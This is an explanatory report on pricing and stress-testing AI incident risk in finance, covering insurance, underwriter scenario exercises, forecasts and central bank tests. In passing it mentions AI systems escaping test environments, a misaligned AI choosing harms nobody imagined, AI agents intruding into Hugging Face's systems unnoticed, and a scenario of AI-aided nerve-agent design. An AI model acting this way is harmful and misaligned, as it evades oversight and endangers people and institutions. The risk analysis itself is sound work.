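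The second was to measure the regret of preparing too early. Wack's team wrote "phantom" scenarios in which the oil crisis arrived five or 15 years late, and calculated what Shell would have lost by preparing immediately. Suppose a second payment provider costs the imaginary bank $10 million a year (another illustrative figure). If the attack came after 15 years, the bank would have spent $150 million. In the disputed branch without a suspension, a working backup could save it about $215 million, the $335 million cost of the dispute minus the $120 million due to falling bond prices. Early preparation would therefore still pay if the attack came within about 21 years and the backup survived it. If the attack never came, the bank would have wasted the money, so this decision, unlike the one about the bonds, depends on how likely the bank thinks an attack is.

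## Estimating the probability and cost of a scenario

To decide whether to pay for a second payment provider, the imaginary bank in the previous section needs to know roughly how often attacks will happen and what they will cost.

Insurers, who have the most practice at such estimates, estimate frequency (the number of events per year) separately from severity (the cost of an event) because the two depend on different things. Sealing off an AI developer's test environment should make escapes rarer, while a good backup reduces the cost of an outage but not its likelihood. Multiplying frequency by mean severity gives the expected annual loss.

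Two risks with the same expected annual loss can be very different to insure. In a hypothetical example, one insurer covers mistakes by a company's chatbot and another covers the failure of an AI model that a large company depends on.

| | Chatbot mistakes | Model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 10 a year | 1 in 100 years |
| Cost of each | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected annual loss | $10 million | $10 million |
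| Loss in a typical year | About $10 million | Nothing |
| Loss in the worst year in 200 | $19 million | $1 billion |

European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For the chatbot insurer, losses in that year are $9 million above average, so if investors want an 8 per cent annual return on the capital, it must charge about $0.7 million on top of the expected loss. The other insurer must add about $79 million. Excluding running costs, the fair prices are therefore about $11 million and $89 million a year.

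### Why short records mislead

These calculations assume that the insurer knows the mean loss. Suppose that 99 out of 100 AI incidents cost $1 million and the other one costs $1 billion, so the true mean is about $11 million. There is a 90 per cent chance that a record of ten incidents contains no large one, in which case the analyst will estimate the mean at $1 million. If the record contains one large incident, the estimate will be about $101 million. The estimate will therefore be either about one-eleventh of the true mean or at least nine times the true mean.

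Losses are called heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. A standard description is the Pareto distribution:

probability that a loss exceeds x = (m ÷ x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss, and a lower α means a heavier tail. With m at $1 million and α at 1.1, the mean is αm ÷ (α − 1), or $11 million. Half of that mean comes from incidents costing more than $1 billion, which make up one in 2,000. A record of 50 incidents would almost certainly include none that large. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Real losses cannot exceed the total value at risk, so the analyst can cap them, but the estimate then depends mostly on where the cap is set.

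The frequency of an event that has never happened is also hard to estimate. If an event happens once a year on average, there is a 5 per cent chance of three years without one. So three years without an event rule out only rates above about one a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Records of past AI incidents and lawsuits also provide little information about an attack on a payment system. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study by the American research institute RAND. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Insurers' claims data have gaps too. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning the insurer Allianz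 Commercial gave in November that confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure, because losses are hidden in cyber, liability and other policies.

### Stories priced by underwriters

When records can't supply a scenario's probability and cost, someone has to estimate them by judgement. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to organise that judgement, modelled on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. In one round, insurers were given a scenario in which a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137 explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario included the wind speed and the boundaries of the contaminated area. Insurers then estimated their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

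The terrorism exercise asks for losses but not for a probability. The AI version would ask for both, in repeated rounds:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a charity, writes a detailed story of one AI catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess and price risks for insurers, estimate the story's probability over a given period and its cost.
3. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
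4. The agency combines the expected losses from real and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes another story.

In one sample story, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars on five lines. 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system closes. The story gives an underwriter a number of victims to work with and shows where somebody could have intervened, for example by monitoring the model for such requests.

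The mathematics behind the proposal is a Lévy process, a model that combines gradual change with sudden jumps:

X = at + sw − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

X is the accumulated result after t years, at is a steady trend, and sw is ordinary random fluctuation. N is the number of catastrophes so far, and each Z is the cost of one. If, on average, catastrophes occur λ times a year and cost ξ each, the expected annual loss from them is λξ, which is again frequency times severity.

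The model divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who writes no scenarios will think of only a share π of the imagined risk, and will understate the expected loss by (1 − π)λξ, where λξ is the expected annual loss from that risk. Suppose underwriters expect an attack costing $100 billion once in 50 years, or an average of $2 billion a year. An analyst who thinks of a quarter of that risk without scenarios will understate the expected loss by $1.5 billion a year.

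This result is weaker than it looks because it measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true figure. λ is the number of events divided by the number of years, but an imagined catastrophe has no events to count, so its λ is a matter of judgment. The model allows for errors in the estimated costs but assumes that they average to zero. If the underwriters had overestimated the attack tenfold, the true figure would be $0.2 billion a year, and the analyst's $0.5 billion would be much closer to it than their $2 billion.

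Carpenter and colleagues discuss exaggerated fears. Their main safeguard, like the one suggested in the previous section, is to separate the scenario writers from the underwriters, so that the underwriters are free to assign a very low probability to a frightening scenario.

Other assumptions are harder to defend. The mean loss has to be finite, which excludes the heaviest-tailed distributions. Catastrophes have to occur independently, but one newly discovered weakness can set off a string of attacks. The paper acknowledges this and adds that a misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. The scenarios also must not overlap, or the same loss will be counted twice.

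The paper reports no trial. A cheap trial would give the same ten scenarios to several teams of underwriters working separately. If their probabilities differed by a factor of 100, the average would be of little use. The cost estimates would probably be more reliable than the probabilities, since insurers at least know which policies they have sold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) urges the US government to run its terrorism exercise for the most severe AI risks.

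### A $3.5 trillion attack on payments

The London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system, a scenario much closer to the one in the previous section. It measured the damage by the economic output lost over five years. The attack is one of nine worldwide shocks that Lloyd's modelled across 107 countries with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies.

| Severity | Probability | Lloyd's label | Output lost over five years |
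|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | 1 in 30 years | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | 1 in 200 years | About $9 trillion (inferred from the average) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | 1 in 1,000 years | $16 trillion |

The probability-weighted average loss is $3.5 trillion. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion of this, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of about $140 billion.

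It is unclear what period that $140 billion covers. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as the chance of an attack in the next five years, but a one-in-30-year event has a 3.3 per cent chance of happening in any given year and about a 16 per cent chance over five years. The expected loss is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, or $140 billion a year if they are annual, as the labels imply. Anyone using the figure should check this first, because a fivefold difference could reverse a decision.

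About half of the expected loss comes from the mildest version, unlike in the heavy-tailed example above, because the estimate leaves out losses above $16 trillion. The probabilities are judgements that Lloyd's says it based on several risk factors, and they predate AI agents that can break into companies by themselves.

For comparison, Lloyd's puts the cost of a pandemic at $13.6 trillion. Both this figure and the one for a payments attack measure lost output, very little of which insurers would cover. Worldwide premiums for cyber insurance were just over $9 billion in 2022, so the average payments attack would cost almost 400 times that amount. These figures give a sense of scale, but a bank still has to estimate its own losses.

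### What insurers have done about AI

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so the cover they will and won't sell is evidence too. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six tests of whether a risk is insurable:

- Losses happen by chance.
- Insurers can estimate their probability and cost.
- One customer's loss does not make another's more likely.
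- The largest possible loss has a limit.
- Customers can afford a premium that covers the risk.
- Customers do not cause the losses on purpose.

Many American insurers are preparing to exclude AI. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies, removing cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation arising from generative AI. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more and more insurers file to use these clauses. Nobody seems to know how many have actually used them, and RAND found no data on it. W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for some specialist policies. Hinton notes that it would leave an executive without cover in a lawsuit over exaggerated claims about the company's AI.

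Some insurers cover losses that others exclude, so an exclusion does not show that a risk is uninsurable. Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018. The specialist firm Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026, and its competitor AIUC advertises $50 million. These products suggest that insurers can price errors that hurt one customer at a time, such as a chatbot inventing a legal precedent. However, Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements, and the contracts may cover less.

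The largest group of insurers has done neither. Their policies don't mention AI, so customers might be paid but have a good chance of facing a dispute. One incident can also involve several policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL described four AI losses in September, including a payment fraud using a deepfake and an outage at an important AI provider, but did not say publicly which policy would cover each. Some British insurers have begun to state their AI cover explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His point is fair, although brokers have a financial interest in the matter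 because they earn their money by arranging cover.

#### Many claims from one model

The hardest risk to insure is a fault in one AI model that produces claims from thousands of customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers like the one in the second column of the first table, each with a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion in a year. If their losses are independent, four customers have losses in the worst year in 200, for a total of $4 billion. The insurer can spread the capital for that year across its customers and charge each about $12 million. If all 100 rely on the same model, they all lose $1 billion in the same year, about once a century, for a total of $100 billion. The expected loss is the same, but the price goes back up to $89 million each.

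A policy limit caps the size of each claim but not the number of claims, so 10,000 claims at a $25 million limit, all from one faulty model, would cost $250 billion. None of the products Leung and colleagues examined covers losses that hit many insurers' customers at once. In their view, such losses fail three of the six tests of insurability: they are not independent, they have no clear limit, and the premium would be too high.

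Customers can't make their risks fully independent by using different AI models. Research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that AI losses can spread even where providers differ (Rosanes, 2026, *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*). RAND's study suggests this could happen if attackers exploited a weakness that many AI systems share, or if a court ruled against a practice that many companies had adopted. In November, the broker Aon also warned about failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*). Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

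Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect such worries to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. Cyber insurance is a good precedent for everyday AI claims but a poor one for catastrophes, because insurers have dealt with catastrophic cyber risks largely by refusing to cover them. Since 2023, for instance, insurers at Lloyd's have had to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies.

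*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier AI companies it covers. The members would have a reason to check one another's safety because they would share the losses. But there are few of them and their systems are similar, so a mutual would spread the losses from one company's mistake better than the losses from a fault they all had.

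### Forecasts that depend on an incident

A planner also needs to know how likely the reactions are. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability that Congress will pass a law on AI safety testing within a year if AI agents cause at least $1 billion of damage before 2028. Conditional forecasts suit scenario planning because a scenario already assumes the incident. The opening section's formula for share prices includes one, p₁, which is the probability that investors give to a costly law after an incident. If the chance of the incident is 5 per cent and the chance of a law after it is 30 per cent, the chance of both is 1.5 per cent.

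Most existing surveys cover much larger and more distant events. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022, the median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave about 2 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The answers predate ChatGPT and do not cover how share prices or legislators would react to a three-day outage.

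Good forecasting questions are difficult to write. Carpenter and colleagues observe that most prediction markets, where people bet on events, use vague questions, such as whether there will be a terrorist attack in Paris before a given date. Anyone writing a question about AI incidents has to specify who decides the cause and when. For example, a market on AI-enabled attacks that settled on 17 July 2026 would have paid out on the Hugging Face intrusion four days before OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

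Scoring forecasts that depend on an incident happening is harder still. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the forecast event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent that a law will pass after an incident scores 0.49 if it passes and 0.09 if it fails. If the incident never happens, the forecast can't be scored. If the true chance is 40 per cent, it takes nearly 100 scored questions to tell a forecaster who always says 40 per cent from one who always says 60. If each condition has a 5 per cent chance of being met, that means asking about 2,000 questions.

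Forecasters can at least check that their estimates are consistent. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance of an incident, a 30 per cent chance of a law if there is one and a 10 per cent chance of a law if there isn't must put the overall chance of a law at 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10, or 11 per cent. If they say 20 per cent, at least one of their numbers is wrong. Smaller incidents happen often enough to give forecasters some practice, and a forecaster who badly misjudged the reaction to the PHP flaws deserves less trust about a bigger event.

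Even an accurate conditional forecast does not show that the incident would cause the law. Incidents are more likely if AI advances quickly, and in that case Congress might regulate AI even without an incident.

### Leaving the probability out

Some planners prefer not to give scenarios probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but not their odds. John Kay and Mervyn King add "radical uncertainty", where people cannot even imagine all the events. On this view, a planner who gives a scenario a 2 per cent probability is claiming knowledge that nobody has. Managers also tend to take such a figure as permission to ignore the scenario, or to argue about the number when they should be deciding what to do.

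A decision about whether to spend money implies a probability, even if nobody states it. The imaginary bank's second payment provider costs $10 million a year and would save about $215 million in an attack whose cause stayed in dispute. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack is above 10 ÷ 215, or about 5 per cent. A manager who turns the provider down but refuses to name a probability is acting as if the chance were lower than that.

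The two positions can be reconciled. Planners can write the scenario without assigning it a probability, work out the break-even probability, and then ask forecasters only whether the true probability is above or below it. If every estimate falls between 0.5 and 2 per cent, the bank can decline the second provider even though the highest estimate is four times the lowest. If the estimates run from 1 to 20 per cent, they don't show whether the second provider is worth buying. The bank may then reasonably pay more than the expected loss, as homeowners do when they buy insurance, if it could not survive the loss itself.

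## How central banks and supervisors run stress tests

A bank that writes its own scenarios can leave out whatever it would rather not examine, and it cannot see other banks' accounts. Supervisors therefore run tests in which many firms face the same scenario. The best-known tests measure losses, but an AI safety incident could shut down a bank's services, or set off selling across a market, without at first causing large losses at any one bank. Supervisors have developed other kinds of test for those cases.

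### From a scenario to a capital ratio

In a capital test, the supervisor sets out how unemployment, house prices, interest rates and share prices would move over two to five years. Banks or supervisors then use statistical models to estimate how many borrowers would stop paying. For each type of loan,

loss = amount lent × share of it in default × share of that the bank never recovers

The imaginary bank from the previous two sections has $38 billion of loans, $2 billion of company bonds and $4 billion of capital, which is 16 per cent of its $25 billion of risk-weighted assets. Suppose a loss of control causes AI shares to collapse, and a three-year recession follows. All the inputs are invented.

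| Item | Calculation | Effect on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $20 billion × 5% × 20% | −$200 million |
| Loans to ordinary businesses | $17 billion × 10% × 40% | −$680 million |
| Loans to AI-dependent companies | $1 billion × 40% × 50% | −$200 million |
| Company bonds | $2 billion × 4 years' duration × 3 points | −$240 million |
| Three years' profit before these losses | | +$600 million |
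| Total | | −$720 million |

Capital falls to $3.28 billion, which would be 13.1 per cent of the original risk-weighted assets. But the remaining borrowers are now riskier, which raises risk-weighted assets to, say, $28 billion and lowers the ratio to 11.7 per cent. About a third of the total fall in the ratio comes from the higher risk weights on loans that borrowers are still repaying.

If the supervisor's minimum is 8 per cent, the bank passes with about $1 billion to spare. It would fail only if a quarter of its ordinary business loans defaulted instead of a tenth. Past recessions give some idea of how likely that is, but there is no such record for the AI-dependent companies, and the 40 per cent in the table is a guess.

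In Britain and the euro area, banks do much of the calculation with their own models and supervisors challenge the results. The US Federal Reserve uses its own models. Banks have a motive to be optimistic, while a mistake in a central bank's model affects every bank's result in the same direction.

In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England concluded from that year's capital test that British banks could keep supporting the economy even if conditions were much worse than expected. It also lowered its benchmark for the core capital required of the banking system as a whole, from about 14 to about 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The test simulated a severe economic downturn, so the result is only weak evidence of how banks would cope with an AI-enabled attack on payments.

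A capital test can also miss the moment a bank fails. In the payment scenario's disputed branch, the imaginary bank ran out of cash within a week, but its capital ratio a year later was still above 14 per cent. Supervisors check cash separately, usually by assuming that customers withdraw a set share of each kind of deposit over a month.

### How soon do services return?

The ten-day outage in the same scenario cost the bank $50 million directly, or 0.2 percentage points of its capital ratio. That loss would hardly show in a capital test, but customers would have gone ten days without card payments. In a cyber or operational test, supervisors therefore measure how long a disruption lasts. They assume an attack or breakdown has already happened and examine how a firm would find the damage, keep essential services going and restore the rest.

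The Bank of England's benchmark is for payments to be completed on the day they are due. In 2022 it tested banks against an attack that corrupted the data behind retail payments. It concluded that meeting the deadline might sometimes do more harm than missing it, because a bank that restarts too early can send false records to everyone else. An AI incident would make that choice harder, since staff might not know whether an intruding agent was still in the system.

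The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a similar test on 109 banks in 2024. In its scenario, an attack got past all of a bank's defences and damaged the databases of its core systems. Every bank described its response in a questionnaire, and 28 also had to actually recover their systems and show supervisors the evidence. The ECB found that the banks generally had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It used the results in its regular assessments of each bank but did not use them directly to set capital requirements.

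The scenario began after the attackers had got in, so it would work equally well for a criminal gang, a runaway AI agent or a faulty update. This helps when the cause of an incident may be in dispute for weeks. But a questionnaire about one bank's recovery cannot show whether a hundred banks could all get help from the same few repair specialists on the same day.

Since January 2025, the EU's digital resilience law, DORA, has also required the most important financial firms to let skilled testers attack their working systems at least once every three years, using methods that real criminals use. The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Good paperwork is much less likely to get a firm through these tests than through a questionnaire. But a bank that finished one in early 2025 could wait until 2028 for the next, even though AI agents that can break into companies by themselves have appeared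 since.

### Letting firms affect one another

Three investment funds might each plan to raise $5 billion in a crisis by selling corporate bonds to the same dealers, who will buy only $6 billion in total. Each fund would pass a stress test run on it alone, but together they would need to sell $15 billion.

In a system-wide test, supervisors collect firms' planned responses, work out how these would affect prices and lending, then share the results with the firms and ask what they would do next. The Bank of England completed its first test of this kind in November 2024, with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. One finding was that some funds counted on borrowing more in a crisis than their banks were prepared to lend them.

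The second exercise is still running and covers private markets, meaning investment in and lending to companies outside the public share and bond markets. Its five-year scenario begins with a breakdown in global trade. Shares fall 35 per cent, inflation and the Bank of England's interest rate both reach 7 per cent, and Britain has its deepest recession since 2008, according to *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026). The 46 participants include the investment firms Ares and Carlyle and the banks Goldman Sachs and Barclays. They all volunteered, so the weakest lenders may be missing.

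AI is a small part of this scenario, and published descriptions of that part differ. Lyon reported that AI disrupts software companies faster than before. But according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, AI companies lose value and AI development slows. Both could be true if existing tools take customers from software firms while a shortage of chips holds back new models. Neither version includes an AI system going out of control or helping anyone attack a bank.

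### British plans for AI tests

British officials discussed AI stress tests before any politician demanded one. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, said in a speech in October 2024 that they might be valuable, and Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said the same at a parliamentary hearing a year later.

On 20 January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests. The tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) quotes Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, as saying "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared" for a major AI incident.

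The first sign of a response came on 5 March, when Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank would rehearse the economic effects of AI replacing large numbers of workers and businesses. The Bank would also consider adding this scenario to its ordinary bank tests, because unemployed people and failing companies default on loans. This economic change would be slow, so testing for it would not prepare a bank for an AI safety incident.

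In April, Breeden (2026) gave the Bank's formal reply in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, agreeing that stress tests were valuable and describing three pieces of work. Bank staff were analysing a range of economic and market outcomes from AI so that the Bank's wider stress tests would take them into account. They were also adding AI scenarios to cyber and operational tests, and working on the simulations of herding by AI trading agents described earlier.

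This was less than the committee had asked for. In-house analysis can show the Bank which outcomes to worry about, but firms learn little from it because they do not have to work out their own losses or decisions. A simulation of artificial traders has the same limit, since the Bank chooses how they behave. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes one such project, Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Real firms rarely give AI agents that much freedom. In an official survey published in October, 46 per cent of responding firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent used agents with broad autonomy.

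#### More severe scenarios

Anthropic's Mythos model, announced days after Breeden signed her letter, changed the emphasis from markets to cyberattacks. On 9 July the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told the committee that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. In Bailey (2026), *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, he wrote that future cyber tests would probably give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to failures that spread through shared suppliers.

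The Financial Policy Committee used three indicative scenarios to reach this view. The scenarios depend on how fast firms find and repair weaknesses, whether new models help attackers or defenders more, and how soon criminals get the best models. In all three, banks have more flaws to repair, and Bailey warned that rushed repairs could cause a crisis even without an attacker.

Bailey also saw reasons for calm, because success in a simulated environment did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets, and other evidence suggested that they still struggled to work persistently and covertly. His letter is dated the day OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. His caution was reasonable, since most of the agents' actions failed and he expected the limits to shrink. But the agents then worked inside another company's systems for days without OpenAI noticing,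 and a scenario based on his July assessment would have needed changes within two weeks.

Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 group of large economies. On 28 August he repeated the warning to G20 finance ministers and central bankers, saying that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system, according to Randall (2026) in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. The FSB wanted countries to be able to recover from simultaneous disruption at several institutions, and to agree on procedures for releasing the most capable models safely.

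On 21 October Bloomberg reported that turmoil caused by AI was one of the options for the next system-wide test. A second source said the Bank had made no decision, and a third said there were options other than AI. The current test does not end until 2027, so even if the Bank chose AI, there would be no results for a long time.

#### What has actually happened

The firmest plan is the frontier AI scenario in the Bank's 2027 cyber and operational test. Business Quarter reported that 88 per cent of firms responding to a recent official survey expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. The Bank is also updating CBEST, its programme of simulated attacks on financial firms, to reflect what attackers can now do.

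| British exercise | Role of AI | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation of a cloud provider's failure | None reported | Held in October 2026 |
| System-wide test of private markets | One part of a trade and recession scenario | Running, due to end in 2027 |
| Analysis of AI's economic effects | Main subject | Under way inside the Bank |
| Simulated markets with AI agents | Main subject | Under way, with foreign partners |
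| Exercise for authorities on simultaneous incidents | Main subject | Scheduled for December 2026 |
| Cyber and operational test | One scenario | Planned for 2027 |
| Next system-wide test | Possible subject | Undecided |

No British supervisor appears to have finished a stress test in which firms had to respond to an AI safety incident. The October simulation comes closest in its effects, because a bank that loses its cloud provider faces much the same problem as one that loses an AI service. It was also the only exercise in the table that did not require anyone to imagine a new technology.

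### North America and international bodies

Other authorities have mostly published warnings and guidance rather than run tests, and Randall described two examples. Canada's bank supervisor and its financial consumer agency projected in a joint report that 70 per cent of financial institutions would be using AI by 2026, up from about 30 per cent in 2019. They cited the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which caused about $5.4 billion in losses, as an example of the danger of relying on a few suppliers. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, told its members to supervise AI-written messages to clients as strictly as any others.

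The Federal Reserve's annual capital test covers recessions and market shocks. The simulation of missing bank payments described earlier was research by economists at the New York Fed, so it did not require banks to change anything. As of early December 2026, no American, Canadian or euro-area supervisor appears to have run a stress test of an AI incident.

International bodies cannot test banks themselves. The FSB has drawn up 12 practices for using AI responsibly, which cover testing and incident management. The G7's cyber expert group, which the Bank of England leads jointly with the US Treasury, planned in July to expand its AI work quickly. International coordination matters because an attack on a shared supplier would cross borders at once, while every test described so far covers only one authority's jurisdiction. Bailey thought international cooperation needed to make more progress.

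### Passes that came before failures

Stress tests have a poor record of finding weak firms before a crisis. The most thoroughly studied case is Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages. From 2002 their regulator used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed. Both still met that requirement in early 2008. The government took control of them that September and had put in almost $190 billion by 2012.

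Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, re-examined the part of the test that predicted defaults on ordinary 30-year mortgages and found two mistakes, either of which alone would have made the companies look safer than they were. The regulator never updated the model's equations with new data while the rule was in force, so the model's predictions still reflected older loans after lenders had relaxed their standards. The scenario also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Because the regulator had written the model into a published rule, the model was slow to change and the companies could see in advance how the test would treat each kind of loan.

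A different problem arose with Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that needed rescuing within three months of passing the European test of July 2011. Supervisors had estimated that its core capital ratio would still be 10.4 per cent after two years of stress, more than twice the 5 per cent pass mark. Belgium bought Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and three governments agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

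Dexia passed the 2011 European stress test, but it had financed long-term assets with short-term loans, and lenders stopped renewing them. The test measured banks' capital but not their ability to replace lost funding. Banks also did not have to use market prices to value government bonds they meant to keep, although Greek bonds already traded far below face value. In 2010, Ireland's two largest banks had also passed a European test, four months before Ireland needed an international rescue.

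Passing a stress test is evidence that a bank is sound only if the test measures the relevant weakness. Suppose 5 per cent of banks are weak, and a test fails 60 per cent of the weak banks and 5 per cent of the sound ones. A bank that passes then has about a 2 per cent chance of being weak, so the test was worth running. But if the test does not measure the weakness, weak banks fail no more often than sound ones. A bank that passes still has a 5 per cent chance of being weak, and investors who are reassured by the result are worse off than before.

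American regulators missed Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed in 2023. The bank had grown so fast that its first Federal Reserve stress test was not due until 2024. The severe scenario in the 2022 test also assumed very low interest rates, whereas rising rates caused the bank's losses.

#### Is it fair to judge tests this way?

Supervisors can fairly reply that a stress test is a calculation about one scenario, so a bank that fails in different circumstances does not prove it wrong. The examples are also biased, because people remember Dexia and forget the banks that passed and survived. But governments publish the results largely to reassure people about real dangers, so it is reasonable to judge them by that purpose. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), economists linked to the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed the evidence in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*.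 They knew of no test of a whole financial system before the 2008 crisis that had identified the weaknesses behind it.

The survival of large banks in Europe and America during the deep recession of 2020 is weak evidence that stress tests work. Governments responded to the pandemic by paying wages and guaranteeing loans on a huge scale, which prevented many of the defaults in the scenarios.

### Better at raising capital than at prediction

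The strongest case for stress tests comes from the United States in 2009. During the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve estimated that the 19 largest banking groups could lose $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion in new capital. The government promised to supply whatever they could not raise. Almost all of the capital came from private investors or from sales and exchanges of the banks' assets and shares.

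*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found from share prices that investors had already identified which banks would be short of capital, but learned the size of the shortfalls from the test. *Supervisors as Information Producers* (Petrella and Resti, 2013) reached a similar conclusion about the 2011 European test that Dexia passed. Supervisors had published more than 3,000 figures on each bank, and investors could apply harsher assumptions to them than the supervisors had. Greenwood and colleagues used the same data for their model of fire sales.

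Core capital at the large American banks rose from about 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12 per cent by 2016. It is unclear how much of this rise came from the tests, because tougher international rules came in during the same years. The evidence on risk-taking is better. Kok, Müller and colleagues, in *The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-Wide Stress Test*, compared banks that were in the 2016 European test with banks that were not, and found that the tested banks later reduced their credit risk.

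A bank can raise its capital ratio by lending less, which may not benefit the public. The imaginary bank ended its test with $3.28 billion of capital and $28 billion of risk-weighted assets. To reach 13 per cent, it could raise $360 million from shareholders or cut its risk-weighted assets by about $2.8 billion, mostly by refusing loans. After the 2011 test, European supervisors told some banks to reach a ratio of 9 per cent. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) found that these banks did so by lending less, without increasing their equity. The American banks of 2009 had to raise a fixed dollar amount of capital, so shrinking would not have satisfied the Federal Reserve.

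This success would be hard to repeat in a test of AI incidents. A bank can sell new shares within weeks, but replacing an old payment system may take years, and no government can provide a substitute in the meantime. Disclosure would also help less, because publishing how long each bank takes to restore its records would show attackers which banks are most vulnerable. This is presumably one reason the ECB released only general findings in 2024.

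### Mistakes that an AI test would probably repeat

Relying on an out-of-date model is the mistake most likely to recur. The mortgage test failed after about six years without an update. In AI, Bailey's July assessment was in doubt within two weeks, and the Bank's 2027 test will probably use a scenario its staff wrote months earlier. Staff could wait until shortly before the test to specify the attackers' abilities, or start from the damage, as the ECB did. Neither approach helps estimate loan losses in a capital test, where the default rates of AI-dependent companies will be guesses for years.

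Supervisors are also likely to split the problem as they did with Dexia. In its November report, the Bank of England warned that AI was deepening the links within the financial system and that several weaknesses could now fail at once. Yet it plans to test falling AI shares in one exercise and failed computers in another. The imaginary bank was in trouble only because an outage, nervous customers and falling bond prices came in the same week. Combining such shocks would make a test harder to run and its results harder to interpret, but even a modest version would be useful. The supervisor could tell the 2027 participants on the third day of the simulated outage that share prices had fallen and a wave of withdrawals had begun.

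Supervisors may also avoid scenarios that are politically awkward. In 2011, European supervisors were reluctant to base a public test on the open default of a European government. British supervisors might be just as reluctant to publish a test that assumes the US government cuts off access to an American model. The US government did this to all foreign nationals on 12 June 2026, and a bank could quickly work out which of its services would have stopped during the 18 days the cutoff lasted.

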